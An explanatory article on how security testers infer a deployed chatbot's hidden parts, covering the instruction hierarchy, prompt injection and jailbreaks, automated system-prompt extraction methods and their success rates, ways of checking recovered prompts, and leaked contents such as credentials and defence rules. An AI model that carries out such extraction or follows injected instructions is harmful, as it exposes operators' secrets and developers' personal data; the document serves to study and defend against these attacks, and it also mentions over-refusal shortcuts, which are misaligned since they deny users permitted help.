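# How security testers learn a chatbot's internals from system prompts, reasoning traces and refusals

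## What is a deployed chatbot made of, and how much of it can a user see?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should follow. A chatbot combines such a model with a conversation window and with instructions, stored information and safety checks that users mostly don't see. Security testers, often called red-teamers, try to make chatbots break the rules set for them so that the companies running them can fix weaknesses before someone exploits them. Many testers can use only the text box, so they have to infer from the replies what instructions the model received, what other text it was given, how its developer trained it and why it refused a request.

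Security testers have trouble working out a chatbot's internals because the model is only one part of the system that answers them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on the company's public rules for how its models should behave, lists custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers of the system that users deal with.

### One message on its way through a product

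Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot where a parcel is. The shop is the operator, the business that builds an application on a model from a developer such as OpenAI. The application first assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for that reply. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual contents as system instructions, conversation history, user messages, retrieved content and tool outputs. For the shop, these might be a page of rules about tone and refunds, the last few exchanges, the customer's question (possibly the shortest item), an extract from the help pages and the courier's tracking record.

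The system prompt is text that the operator places before the conversation to set the model's role, rules and tools. OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), distinguishes "system" messages, which come from OpenAI, from "developer" messages, which come from the business that built the application. People usually call both the system prompt. OpenAI may insert system messages that the business cannot read and may not know about, so even the business does not necessarily see everything its chatbot receives.

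Software then splits the context into tokens, which are typically words or pieces of words. Some tokens only mark where each message begins and ends and what role it has: system, developer, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool (the output of a program). Every model can process only a limited number of tokens. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the limit, OpenAI drops part of it, preferring to keep the newest and most relevant material. The user may not know which parts the model still receives.

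An input filter may check the customer's message before the model runs. AdvGuard, a research system from Nayan and colleagues, is a specialised filter that looks for attempts to extract the system prompt. A small classifier gives each query a risk score between 0 and 1. Queries that pass go into a graph that links them to similar queries from the same session, because someone can spread an extraction attempt over several questions that each look harmless. If either check flags the query, the application can block it before it reaches the main model and send back a standard denial. Commercial filters may work quite differently, but they can also answer in place of the model.

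If the message gets through, many current models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer. OpenAI may show users and developers a summary of this text, but it hides the text itself, partly because it may contain material that breaks the company's policies and partly for competitive reasons. A trace also may not accurately reflect what determined the answer. The model can also call a tool, in this case the courier's tracking service. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the context as a new message and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces its final reply.

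An output filter may inspect that reply. Some filters suppress answers that overlap with the system prompt. PromptKeeper, which Nayan and colleagues describe among earlier defences, instead has the model answer again with a dummy prompt in place of the real one if its first answer is suspicious. The customer would then presumably read a fluent reply with no sign of the earlier draft.

| Part of the product | Where it comes from | What the user usually sees |
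|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Model developer and operator | Nothing, though testers often recover it |
| Conversation history | User and model | The messages, but not which ones the application has dropped |
| Memory, documents, tool results | Application | Sometimes a part |
| Input filter | Operator or model provider | Nothing, or a standard denial |
| Reasoning trace | Model | Nothing, a summary or the raw text, depending on the product |
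| Output filter | Operator or model provider | Whatever it lets through or puts in place of the answer |
| Final answer | Model | All of it |

### What training adds

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from the developer's earlier training of the model and appears nowhere in the context. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, describes the usual two stages of training. In pre-training, the models learned from trillions of tokens of text, from which OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material, especially on biosecurity. Post-training then turned them into assistants. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score, to teach them to reason through problems and use tools. Post-training also taught them to refuse many kinds of request, resist attempts to get around those refusals, and rank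 instructions by their source.

Training does not reproduce the written rules exactly, for reasons OpenAI acknowledges. Training can lag behind changes in the rules, teach unwanted behaviour by accident, and miss situations that real users create. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. A tester can therefore learn from a published rulebook what the developer wanted, but the rulebook is only indirect evidence of what a particular model will do.

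### The instruction hierarchy

The ranking of instructions by source is called the instruction hierarchy. For the gpt-oss models, the order from highest to lowest priority is system, developer, user, assistant, tool. If a system message tells the model never to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, write the rule down precisely. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible replies, and let $C_i$ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the $i$-th role, counting down from the top. Then

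$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each role's instructions may narrow the set of acceptable replies as long as at least one remains. In the PIN example, the system message allows only replies without the PIN. None of those replies would satisfy the user's demand, so under this rule the model should ignore it. If the user had asked for an answer in French, the model should follow both instructions, because it can answer in French without giving the PIN.

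The Model Spec adds a level of "root" rules above the system level, which no message can override, and a level of guidelines below the user level, which even hints in the conversation can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants them some. For example, the chatbot is supposed to use a web page it fetches as information, without following instructions on the page.

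The model has to learn all of this in training. For gpt-oss, OpenAI collected examples in which messages from different roles contradict each other, and trained the models to follow the message from the higher-ranked role. Ordinary chat data probably reinforces this. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt in such data, so a model learns to associate system prompts with compliance just by learning the data's statistics.

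Guo and colleagues went further and trained the target model against an attacker model that adapts. The attacker writes a low-priority message intended to make the target break a rule, tries it, and revises it based on the result. A short program checks whether the target's reply kept the rule. The target could learn a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, which would score well but make the model useless. The researchers therefore included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

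The training raised the share of test prompts on which GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, followed the higher-priority instruction from 84.1% to 94.1% on average over 16 benchmarks. Against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so roughly one attack in eight still succeeded. General chat quality fell slightly, with the model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 dropping from 71% to 66%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and some of the tests are internal.

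A language model receives the operator's rules, the role markers and the user's message as a single sequence of tokens. Training makes the model more likely to rank the operator's rules above the user's message, but no separate check enforces that ranking. An operating system, by contrast, checks whether a program has permission before opening a file for it. That check runs in separate code that the program cannot alter, so the wording of the request makes no difference.

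David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with a similar attack on databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 piece for security professionals. In SQL injection, attackers could type commands into a form field and have the database run them. The fix was to tell the database which part of a query is only a value, so that it never executes that part. David C argues that this fix can't be applied to a model because, underneath, it only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He calls such systems "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve the problem.

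This argument rests on how the technology works, and measurements of models' internal states give it some support. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the speaker more by a text's style than by its role label. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also describes models that internally give a user's request more weight than the system rule it violates.

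Even with better labels, whether a sentence counts as an instruction would still depend on everything around it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool that returns an email. Depending on the rest of the conversation, the same email is either plain information or carries a request to share those details. An operating system, by contrast, can settle a file's permissions in advance.

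### Four kinds of attack

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. The attacker doesn't have to be the person chatting. In one of David C's examples, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training or rules forbid, and the attacker is usually the user. System prompt extraction means recovering the hidden system prompt from the model's outputs, word for word or in substance. Privacy leakage is the exposure of personal information or of text from the training data.

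People often confuse these, partly because one can serve another, as when an injection is used to extract a prompt. Nayan and colleagues insist that success at one does not establish success at another. If a tester reports recovering the shop's system prompt, that does not show that the chatbot will issue an unauthorised refund. The harm from recovering the prompt depends largely on what the operator put in it, and OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret.

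The instruction hierarchy gives a tidier way to classify attacks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a user instruction meant to override a system instruction to be safe, and a prompt injection as a tool result meant to override the user's instructions. This fits prompt injections well but jailbreaks less well, because post-training can make a model refuse a request even when no message in the context tells it to. In that case, the jailbreak has to overcome trained behavior, and the context contains no opposing instruction for a tester to find.

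### One refusal, several possible causes

A chatbot could give an identically worded refusal for several different reasons. Suppose a tester asks the shop's chatbot what dose of a painkiller is safe for a dog, and it politely replies that it cannot help. The shop's system prompt may restrict the chatbot to questions about orders. Post-training may have made the model cautious about medical doses, or taught it a crude shortcut that makes it refuse harmless questions too. An input filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model, or an output filter may have discarded a good answer.

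What the tester learns from a refusal depends heavily on its cause. A rule in the system prompt is specific to this shop. A trained refusal is likely to appear in other products that use the same model, while a filter's denial may reveal nothing about the model. The tester cannot reliably identify the cause by asking the chatbot. Under the Model Spec, the model should say openly when it cannot do something, but there are exceptions for privileged information, and a model cannot explain a block on a message it never received.

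### Black-box access and open weights

The tester in this example has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or its internal states. In the threat model that Nayan and colleagues use, an attacker with black-box access can send any query at any time, mix probes with innocent questions, and use every reply, including denials, to plan the next attempt. The attacker has no access to the system prompt, the training data or the model's internal workings.

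Open weights remove some of these limits. Anyone can download the gpt-oss models, write their own system prompt, read the raw reasoning trace and train the model further. Ye and colleagues needed this kind of access for their internal measurements, and their most detailed case study was of gpt-oss-20b. A downloaded model has no operator's prompt or filter, so a refusal can only come from training or from text that the tester supplied.

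A downloaded model is only part of a deployed chatbot. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a "system card" because other people will build the systems around the model. It warns that some of them will have to add safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own services. Testers can therefore use open weights to isolate what training did to that model, but not to learn what a particular company has added around its own model.

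## How are hidden system prompts recovered, and how can a recovered text be checked?

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used a prompt injection to make the chatbot repeat its system prompt. The prompt included the chatbot's internal code name, "Sydney", and an instruction not to disclose it. Another user, Marvin von Hagen, replicated the result on 9 February. On 14 February Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed that the text was genuine.

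Until she did, outsiders had good reason to be unsure. The same chatbot also made false claims about its makers, including that it had murdered one of its developers. Even the code name was weaker evidence than it seemed. The underlying model had also learned it in training, so a tester who recovered only the word "Sydney" could not have known whether it came from the prompt or from training. Testers have faced both problems ever since, because a model can invent a prompt or repeat something it learned in training as if it were one.

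### From handwritten queries to automated search

Early attackers mostly wrote their queries by hand. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLEAK*, automated this. They built stand-in applications from a model they could run themselves and system prompts they had chosen. A program then adjusted the wording of a query until the stand-ins repeated their prompts, starting with the first few tokens of each prompt and moving on to longer and longer stretches. They then sent the finished queries to real applications whose models they could not inspect.

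The opening tokens matter because of how a model writes. Let $e = (e_1, \dots, e_n)$ be the tokens of the system prompt and $q$ the query that follows it. The probability that the model replies with an exact copy of the prompt is

$$\Pr(e \mid e \oplus q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \Pr(e_i \mid e \oplus q,\, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1}),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. Each factor is the chance of the right next token, given the context and the part already copied. Once a reply contains the opening of the prompt, carrying on with the copy is often the likeliest continuation, so much of the difficulty lies in getting it started.

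An exact copy is still hard to get. If the model got each token right 99% of the time, a 500-token prompt would come out intact less than 1% of the time. At 99.99% per token, it would come out intact about 95% of the time. Chatbots also usually choose their tokens partly at random, which introduces errors into the copy. In offline tests on Meta's Llama 2, exact recovery fell from 97% when the model searched for the most probable reply to 56% when it sampled randomly. To deal with this, Hui and colleagues sent several queries and kept what the replies had in common.

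The method recovered the exact system prompt of 68% of the 50 applications tested on Poe, a platform where people publish chatbots they have built on other companies' models. The figure fell to 42% when the attacker used only one query. Handwritten queries from two earlier studies recovered 20% and 2%.

The researchers could check these results against the originals because they chose applications whose developers had made their prompts public, and treated those prompts as secret for the test. This choice may have inflated the figure, since developers who publish a prompt have little reason to protect it, and 55% of the applications on Poe kept theirs confidential. Hui and colleagues report that the attack worked equally well on private prompts, but they tested this on an application of their own.

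A tester can also reconstruct a prompt without the model repeating it. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) describes an earlier method, output2prompt, that infers the prompt from a model's responses to a fixed set of inputs. The inferred text may match the original's purpose but not its exact wording. Nayan and colleagues count all of this as leakage, so two studies that report "successful extraction" may have recovered quite different things.

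### Why a model repeats its instructions

Chatbots routinely repeat text from their context. When the shop's chatbot quotes the returns policy or summarises an earlier message, the task is much like copying out its system prompt. The operator can add a line asking for secrecy, but the model has only a trained tendency to follow it.

Many leaked system prompts contain no instruction to keep them secret. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, recovered text from about a thousand commercial applications and found a secrecy instruction in roughly 52% of the leaked prompts. In nearly half the cases, the model broke no rule its developer had written. The 52% figure can't show whether secrecy instructions help, because the researchers couldn't read the prompts of applications that did not leak.

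Extraction tactics also exploit weaknesses left by training. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the tactics by two such weaknesses, which earlier research on jailbreaks had identified. Some tactics put the request in an unusual form that the model can process but was not trained to refuse. Others use persuasion to set the model's training to be helpful against its training to be careful.

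Yang and colleagues looked for a mechanism inside three open-weight models. For every token it writes, a language model gives each earlier token a weight, known as attention, which governs how much that token contributes to the next step. The researchers put a secrecy instruction and an extraction request in the same context and measured

$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}},$$

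where $A_{\text{def}}$ is the average attention on the tokens of the secrecy instruction and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the average on the tokens of the request. A value of 0.5 means that both receive equal attention. They combined 10 system prompts, 100 secrecy instructions and 200 requests, which gave 200,000 trials per model. The ratio tended to be lower when extraction succeeded, and the difference was already there at the first token of the reply. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift.

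They traced most of the gap to the last step of the calculation. The model first gives each token a raw relevance score, and the request's tokens score slightly higher on average, plausibly because the reply answers the request. A function called softmax then exponentiates the scores to get weights, so a token that scores one point higher gets about 2.7 times the weight.

This is a correlation, and the main measurements come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. A model might attend to the request because it is already going to comply. The researchers built a defence that pulls attention back to the secrecy instruction, and it reduced leakage. But they also trained it directly to refuse extraction requests, so the result doesn't show that the change in attention caused the reduction.

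### Extraction from 1,200 commercial applications

In the same study, Yang and colleagues made the broadest measurement in this literature. They took 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and services from Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Within each platform, they sampled across popularity levels, functions and categories. They collected extraction queries that security communities had published, sent each one to each application ten times, and cleared the chat history after every query session. Clearing the history matters because a model that can still see its earlier answer is likely to stay consistent with it, true or not.

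The researchers had no original prompts to compare with, so they accepted a recovered text in one of two ways. If they could reach the developer, they asked whether the text was the system prompt. Otherwise, they required text with the same meaning to appear in at least 7 of the 10 replies to the same query. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and both had to agree that it was a leak.

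By this standard, 1,064 of 1,200 applications (89%) leaked, with rates ranging from 81.0% to 93.5% depending on the platform. Yang and colleagues anonymised the platforms in their results, so readers can't use the figures to rank companies. The rates also don't measure how much of each prompt came out, or how accurately.

The researchers contacted 368 developers directly. Many of those who answered were surprised that users could get at their prompts, and some removed personal information or revoked exposed credentials. The published rates combine cases that developers confirmed with cases that passed the 7-of-10 rule. Since the researchers counted 1,064 leaks but contacted only 368 developers, most leaks were presumably counted by the rule, without a developer's confirmation.

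### What ten repetitions can rule out

Suppose that a model has no intention-like reason to be consistent and simply produces a particular fabricated prompt in a share $p$ of its replies. If the ten chats are independent, the chance that the fabrication passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The same formula applies to a genuine prompt that the model repeats only some of the time.

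| Share of replies in which the text appears | Chance of at least 7 appearances in 10 |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 60% | 38% |
| 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 99% |

Comparing the prompts a model gives in separate chats will almost always reveal an invented prompt if the model makes up a different one each time, but usually not if it tends to make up the same one.

A genuine prompt that appears in 90% of replies is about 93 times as likely to pass as a fabrication that appears in 30% of them, so a pass is strong evidence in that case. If the fabrication appears in 80% of replies, the genuine prompt is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, and a pass is almost no evidence. The tester usually doesn't know which case applies. A frequently repeated fabrication is plausible, because a model that generates text with little randomness will give nearly the same answer every time, whether or not it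 is true.

The number of queries also matters. If a tester tries 20 different queries, ten times each, and records a leak when any one of them passes, a fabrication that recurs 30% of the time would be recorded as a leak in about 19% of cases, assuming the queries are independent. The rule can also miss a real prompt. A query that makes the model repeat its real prompt in 60% of replies will fail the test about 62% of the time.

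The two reviewers add some protection because they can throw out ordinary answers that happen to recur, such as a chatbot's description of what it can do. But neither has seen the real prompt, so they can agree only that the text looks right.

Still, the results are more believable than the rule alone would suggest. Developers had configured these applications for particular jobs, mostly through system prompts, so most of them very probably had a prompt to find. The recovered texts contained task-specific rules, and a few contained credentials, which a model could hardly have guessed. The developer of a travel-planning application revoked a mapping-service key that had appeared in the output, which came close to proving that the leak was real. The 89% is probably a fair estimate of how many applications revealed at least part of their real prompt, but a much less certain estimate of how many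 revealed all of it.

### Did all 41 models have a prompt to reveal?

Zheng and colleagues claim more. Their automated attacker, they report, succeeded against every one of 41 commercial models in January 2026. The attacker is a code agent, meaning a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps. It has 28 tactics that the researchers designed by hand, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. For each target it picks the tactic $s$ with the highest value of

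$$\text{UCB}(s) = \bar{r}_s + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_s}},$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the tactic's success rate so far, $n_s$ is how often the agent has tried it, $N$ is the total number of attempts, and $c$ is a constant set to $\sqrt{2}$. The second term is a bonus for tactics that the agent has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring instead of settling on the first thing that works. It had up to 20 attempts per model.

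The difficulty varied by type of model. The 12 closed models, which their developers offer only through an online service, took an average of 4.8 conversation turns. The 23 open-weight models averaged 2.4, and the six community fine-tunes, which outside groups have trained further, averaged 1.3. Asking the model once to describe its own guidelines was enough for 33 of the 41.

The researchers mostly had no original text to check against, as in the 1,200-application study, so they used a consistency score. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 meaning identical direction. The score averages two similarities, one between repeated answers to the same tactic and one between answers to different tactics. Zheng and colleagues counted a score of 0.7 or higher as a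 successful extraction.

The 100% success rate depends heavily on that cut-off. The rate would be 90.2% at 0.75, 73.2% at 0.80, and 46.3% at 0.85. But a stricter threshold would not settle the more basic question of whether each of these models had a hidden prompt.

The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models through one interface. Developers who build products on such interfaces normally supply the system prompt themselves. A model's provider may add its own instructions, as OpenAI reserves the right to do, but Zheng and colleagues never establish that all 41 targets had hidden instructions. In particular, a hosting company could easily run any of the 29 open-weight models and fine-tunes without them.

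A model with an empty system prompt can still answer questions about its guidelines, because post-training teaches it to describe itself as a certain company's assistant and as helpful, honest and careful about harm. It might well give similar answers when asked several times in different ways, and so pass the consistency test. A tester relying on that test would then mistake the trained self-description for a system prompt.

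Much of the study's own evidence fits this explanation:

- Zheng and colleagues class 68% of their extractions as "weak semantic", meaning a basic identity and generic guidelines. Another 29% had detailed rules and priorities, and only one model, xAI's Grok, produced actual prompt text.
- Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one under any tactic. It is hard to see why a company would write a competitor's name into its own system prompt. The researchers themselves put the errors down to training on other models' outputs.
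- StepFun's Step3 model named three different developers depending on the tactic. It still scored 0.770 and counted as a success.
- The log for MiniMax M2.1 describes a single extraction and says no further validation was needed, although the results list consistency scores for it, which would take several extractions.

Generic self-descriptions also tend to be similar, whichever company made the model. A useful control would be to compare texts recovered from different companies' models. If those pairs also scored above 0.7, the threshold would be too low to identify a particular prompt.

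The researchers found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and accuracy in multi-turn extractions where they knew the true prompt. Because a prompt existed in all of these cases, the result doesn't show how the consistency score behaves when there isn't one. A high correlation also doesn't mean the two numbers are equal. For four model families, the study reports both a consistency score from the black-box runs and, from a separate experiment, the similarity between the extracted text and a prompt the researchers had planted without telling the model to keep it secret.

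| Model | Consistency of answers, original unknown | Similarity to a planted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version in the first column) | 0.828 | 0.783 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the second most consistent answers, after Grok, but the least accurate of the four. The prompts differ between the columns, so this isn't a direct test of the score.

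The planted prompts are also flawed, because Zheng and colleagues built them from the identities and guidelines that the models had given in the earlier black-box runs. A model could therefore score well by describing itself as it always does, without drawing on the planted text. The experiment lacks a comparison run with an empty system prompt. If the answers in such a run were almost as similar to the planted text, the measured "extraction" would mostly be self-description.

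For some targets, there is good evidence that the attacker works. xAI had published Grok's system prompt, and the recovered text had a similarity of 0.89 to it and included specific product information. The evidence is also strong for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, because its prompts exist as text outside the model. The 100% figure is better read as the share of models that gave a fairly stable account of their own guidelines. Zheng and colleagues partly concede this in their limitations, writing that the score measures agreement and not accuracy for targets without a public original.

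### Stronger checks

Developer confirmation is the best check, since the developer can look up what the model received. Microsoft's statement settled the Sydney case, which von Hagen's replication could not do. A prompt published by the company, as with Grok, provides a similar check if it is the version in use. However, a developer may confirm only the gist of a text, decline to comment, or have commercial reasons to downplay a leak. The most useful confirmation is a word-for-word comparison with the prompt in use on the date of the extraction, but outside testers will rarely get one.

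Testers can also compare a recovered prompt with shipped code. Some products run partly on the user's own computer, and anyone with the right skills can read the system prompts in their software packages. Zheng and colleagues compared the text their attacker recovered from Claude Code with text that others had taken from its software package. The similarity was 0.94 for the prompt of one sub-agent, a helper that explores files and must not change them. Both versions prohibited creating, modifying or deleting files, though much of the wording differed.

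Unlike a developer's yes or no, this check reveals omissions. Two other products had public source code, and the best scores against it were 0.92 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. Without the source code, a tester might have trusted both extractions equally. However, the method cannot be used on a chatbot that runs entirely on a company's servers. Even where it applies, the package may be a different version from the one in use, or the server may add instructions that never reach the user's machine.

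Planted prompts are third because they test the extraction method rather than the text it recovered. The tester sets up an application with a known system prompt, runs the attack repeatedly and counts how often it returns the right text. Ideally the prompt is new and contains arbitrary details, such as an invented room number, that the model could not have learned in training or guessed. The tester should also run the attack with no system prompt, to learn how often the method returns an invented one. A good result makes a finding on a similar product more credible, but the tester still has to assume that the real target behaves like the test application.

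Planted prompts are particularly useful for comparing methods. Zheng and colleagues gave four models a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and allowed each attack three attempts. On three of the models, a fixed catalogue of handwritten templates called Raccoon matched or beat the adaptive attacker, in one case by 0.95 to 0.75. The adaptive attacker won on GPT-4o by 0.73 to 0.70. A method that infers the prompt from ordinary outputs came last on all four. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* extends this kind of test to prompts at five levels of complexity, because newer agents' prompts have more parts than the short role descriptions used in many earlier experiments.

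Even with the original prompt, the tester needs a way to measure how closely the recovered text matches it. Exact matching is clear but strict, since one changed word counts as a failure. Embedding similarity allows for paraphrase, but it can give poor matches high scores. In the Poe experiment, one set of handwritten queries recovered the exact prompt only 2% of the time but still had an average similarity of 0.75. Yang and colleagues found that some models' refusals raised their similarity scores because the explanations used language that resembled the prompt. Two prompts that set refund limits of £50 and £500 would probably also score as nearly identical, although an attacker might care about exactly that difference.

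Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similarity is a proxy for how useful the leaked text is to an attacker. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* proposes measuring that usefulness directly as "adversarial utility", which is how much a recovered prompt helps in a later attack, such as an injection that diverts the application from its task. By that measure, a loose paraphrase that keeps every rule could score higher than a near-perfect copy that gets one tool's name wrong.

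## What does a system prompt tell a tester about the product?

A tester who has recovered the online shop's system prompt, and is confident that it is genuine, has good evidence of what the operator wanted, since somebody chose to include every line, but weaker evidence of what the chatbot does. Most lines fall into five groups, though a single sentence can belong to several.

| Content | A line the shop might have written | What a tester might suspect |
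|---|---|---|
| Persona and style | "You are Pip, a cheerful helper. Keep answers short." | Some of the chatbot's manner comes from the shop |
| Tool descriptions | "Use the refund tool to repay a customer." | The chatbot can move money |
| Safety and legal rules | "Never give medical advice about pets." | A refusal to discuss doses may be specific to this shop |
| Exceptions to those rules | "Discuss an order only with the person who placed it." | The model has to judge who is asking |
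| Corrections of past misbehaviour | "Never promise delivery before Christmas." | The chatbot once made such promises |

Tool descriptions usually matter most for security, because they list what the chatbot can do outside the conversation. Yang and colleagues cite a flaw in Windsurf, a programming assistant. The flaw let attackers use leaked prompt logic to misuse a poorly protected web-reading tool and obtain configuration files. The tester still has to try each tool, because a prompt can describe one that the operator has switched off.

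Exceptions show where the author meant a rule to stop applying, which the rule alone often leaves vague. They can also change quickly. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) found that Anthropic's instructions for its chatbot Claude at first allowed fiction with sexual or violent themes within certain limits. Within months, Anthropic had prohibited graphic versions altogether.

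Corrections are harder to recognise because they look like any other rule. Specificity is probably the best clue. A company can forbid dangerous advice without having had an incident, but it is unlikely to ban a harmless phrase unless the model kept using it. Even then, the prompt's writer may only have feared the problem, or copied the rule from someone else. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared prompts from 62 companies and found that half of the five-word sequences in one prompt from Tencent's programming assistant also appeared in the prompt of Cline, another company's assistant. A rule in shared text may respond to a problem that only its original writer had.

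### Most of the words are about tools

Patsakis and colleagues analysed 407 prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed. Their software split each prompt into blocks of roughly a paragraph and assigned each block to the category whose vocabulary it matched best. Tools and procedures accounted for 58% of the words, formatting and style for 12%, and safety policy for 5%. Among lines with emphatic wording such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", 639 were about tools and 56 about harmful content.

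In a check of 48 blocks, the software had categorised 35 correctly, including four of the six it had labelled as tools and four of the six it had labelled as safety. Errors at that rate could change the percentages considerably, but they are unlikely to reverse a gap of more than ten to one.

In May 2026 the Washington Post published Kevin Schaul's *See the hidden rules behind AI*, as RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) notes. Schaul drew on a public collection of system prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, had persuaded popular chatbots to reveal. According to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, the prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words, and most of the instructions concerned personality or company policy. Claude, for example, must never reproduce song lyrics, and ChatGPT must never use the phrase "If you want".

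Johnson's collection also supplied more than half of the files that Patsakis and colleagues studied, so the disagreement probably doesn't come from a difference in material. The two descriptions more likely differ because one is based on the number of instructions and the other on the number of words. A single tool can take hundreds of words to describe, while a ban on song lyrics takes one sentence. Neumann and colleagues also point out that length is a poor guide to importance, since "be harmless" is short but carries a strong intent.

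Published prompts can mislead in the opposite direction. Patsakis and colleagues compared five of the prompts Anthropic publishes for Claude with leaked versions for the same models.

| Average of five pairs | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

The leaked prompts contained more safety material than the published ones, roughly 1,800 words compared with 1,060 when the averages are multiplied, but they devoted far more words to tool descriptions than to safety. A tester who read only the published text would therefore miss most of what the product can do.

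In four of the five pairs, the leaked file contained between 76% and 94% of the published text's five-word sequences, which is good evidence that the shared text was genuine. In the fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it contained only 38%. The comparison also can't verify the roughly 17,000 words in each leaked file that are not in the published text, which include most of the tool descriptions.

### What small applications leak

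Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts, of which 1,107 configured a chatbot for one purpose, such as teaching beginners German. The single-purpose prompts averaged about 2,800 characters, perhaps a page of text. More than 40% of their sentence-length segments concerned the chatbot's role and identity, compared with a little over 25% in prompts for general-purpose products. Technical instructions about tools and the operating environment appeared in over 20% of the single-purpose prompts and over 40% of the general-purpose ones.

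Yang and colleagues surveyed 1,064 applications and sorted the leaked text by sensitivity. The counts below are approximate because they are converted from percentages.

| What the leaked prompt contained | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task logic: what the application does and by what rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Workflow details, such as tool calls and their parameters | 5.1% | 54 |
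| Knowledge-base content, including private documents | 4.7% | 50 |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 |
| Credentials and other access secrets | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 9 |

The 100% figure for task logic is not very surprising, because the study's reviewers probably wouldn't have accepted a text as a system prompt if it didn't describe the task. But a competitor would need this material to copy the application, so even a leak without secrets can harm the developer.

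The personal data included phone numbers and home addresses. For a tester, credentials are the most urgent finding because they may work outside the chatbot. Developers of small applications may be more prone to putting such data in prompts. Patsakis and colleagues ran an automated checker over their 407 prompts, mostly from larger products. It flagged four for possible secrets, and all four were false alarms.

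The internal defence rules came mainly from one of the six platforms. They described how the underlying model should recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections, so a tester could learn about many applications on that platform from a single leaked prompt. Yang and colleagues warn that attackers could use such rules to design attacks that evade them, but their survey did not test whether this works.

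### The rule against goblins

The system prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, has a rule against mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in Willison, 28 April 2026). Nobody needed to extract the prompt, because OpenAI had posted it when it released the source code of Codex's command-line version, as Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reported.

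A reader could reasonably guess that the model had been talking about goblins too much, and OpenAI confirmed this the next day. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to at least November 2025, when the company found ChatGPT using the word "goblin" 2.75 times as often as before GPT-5.1.

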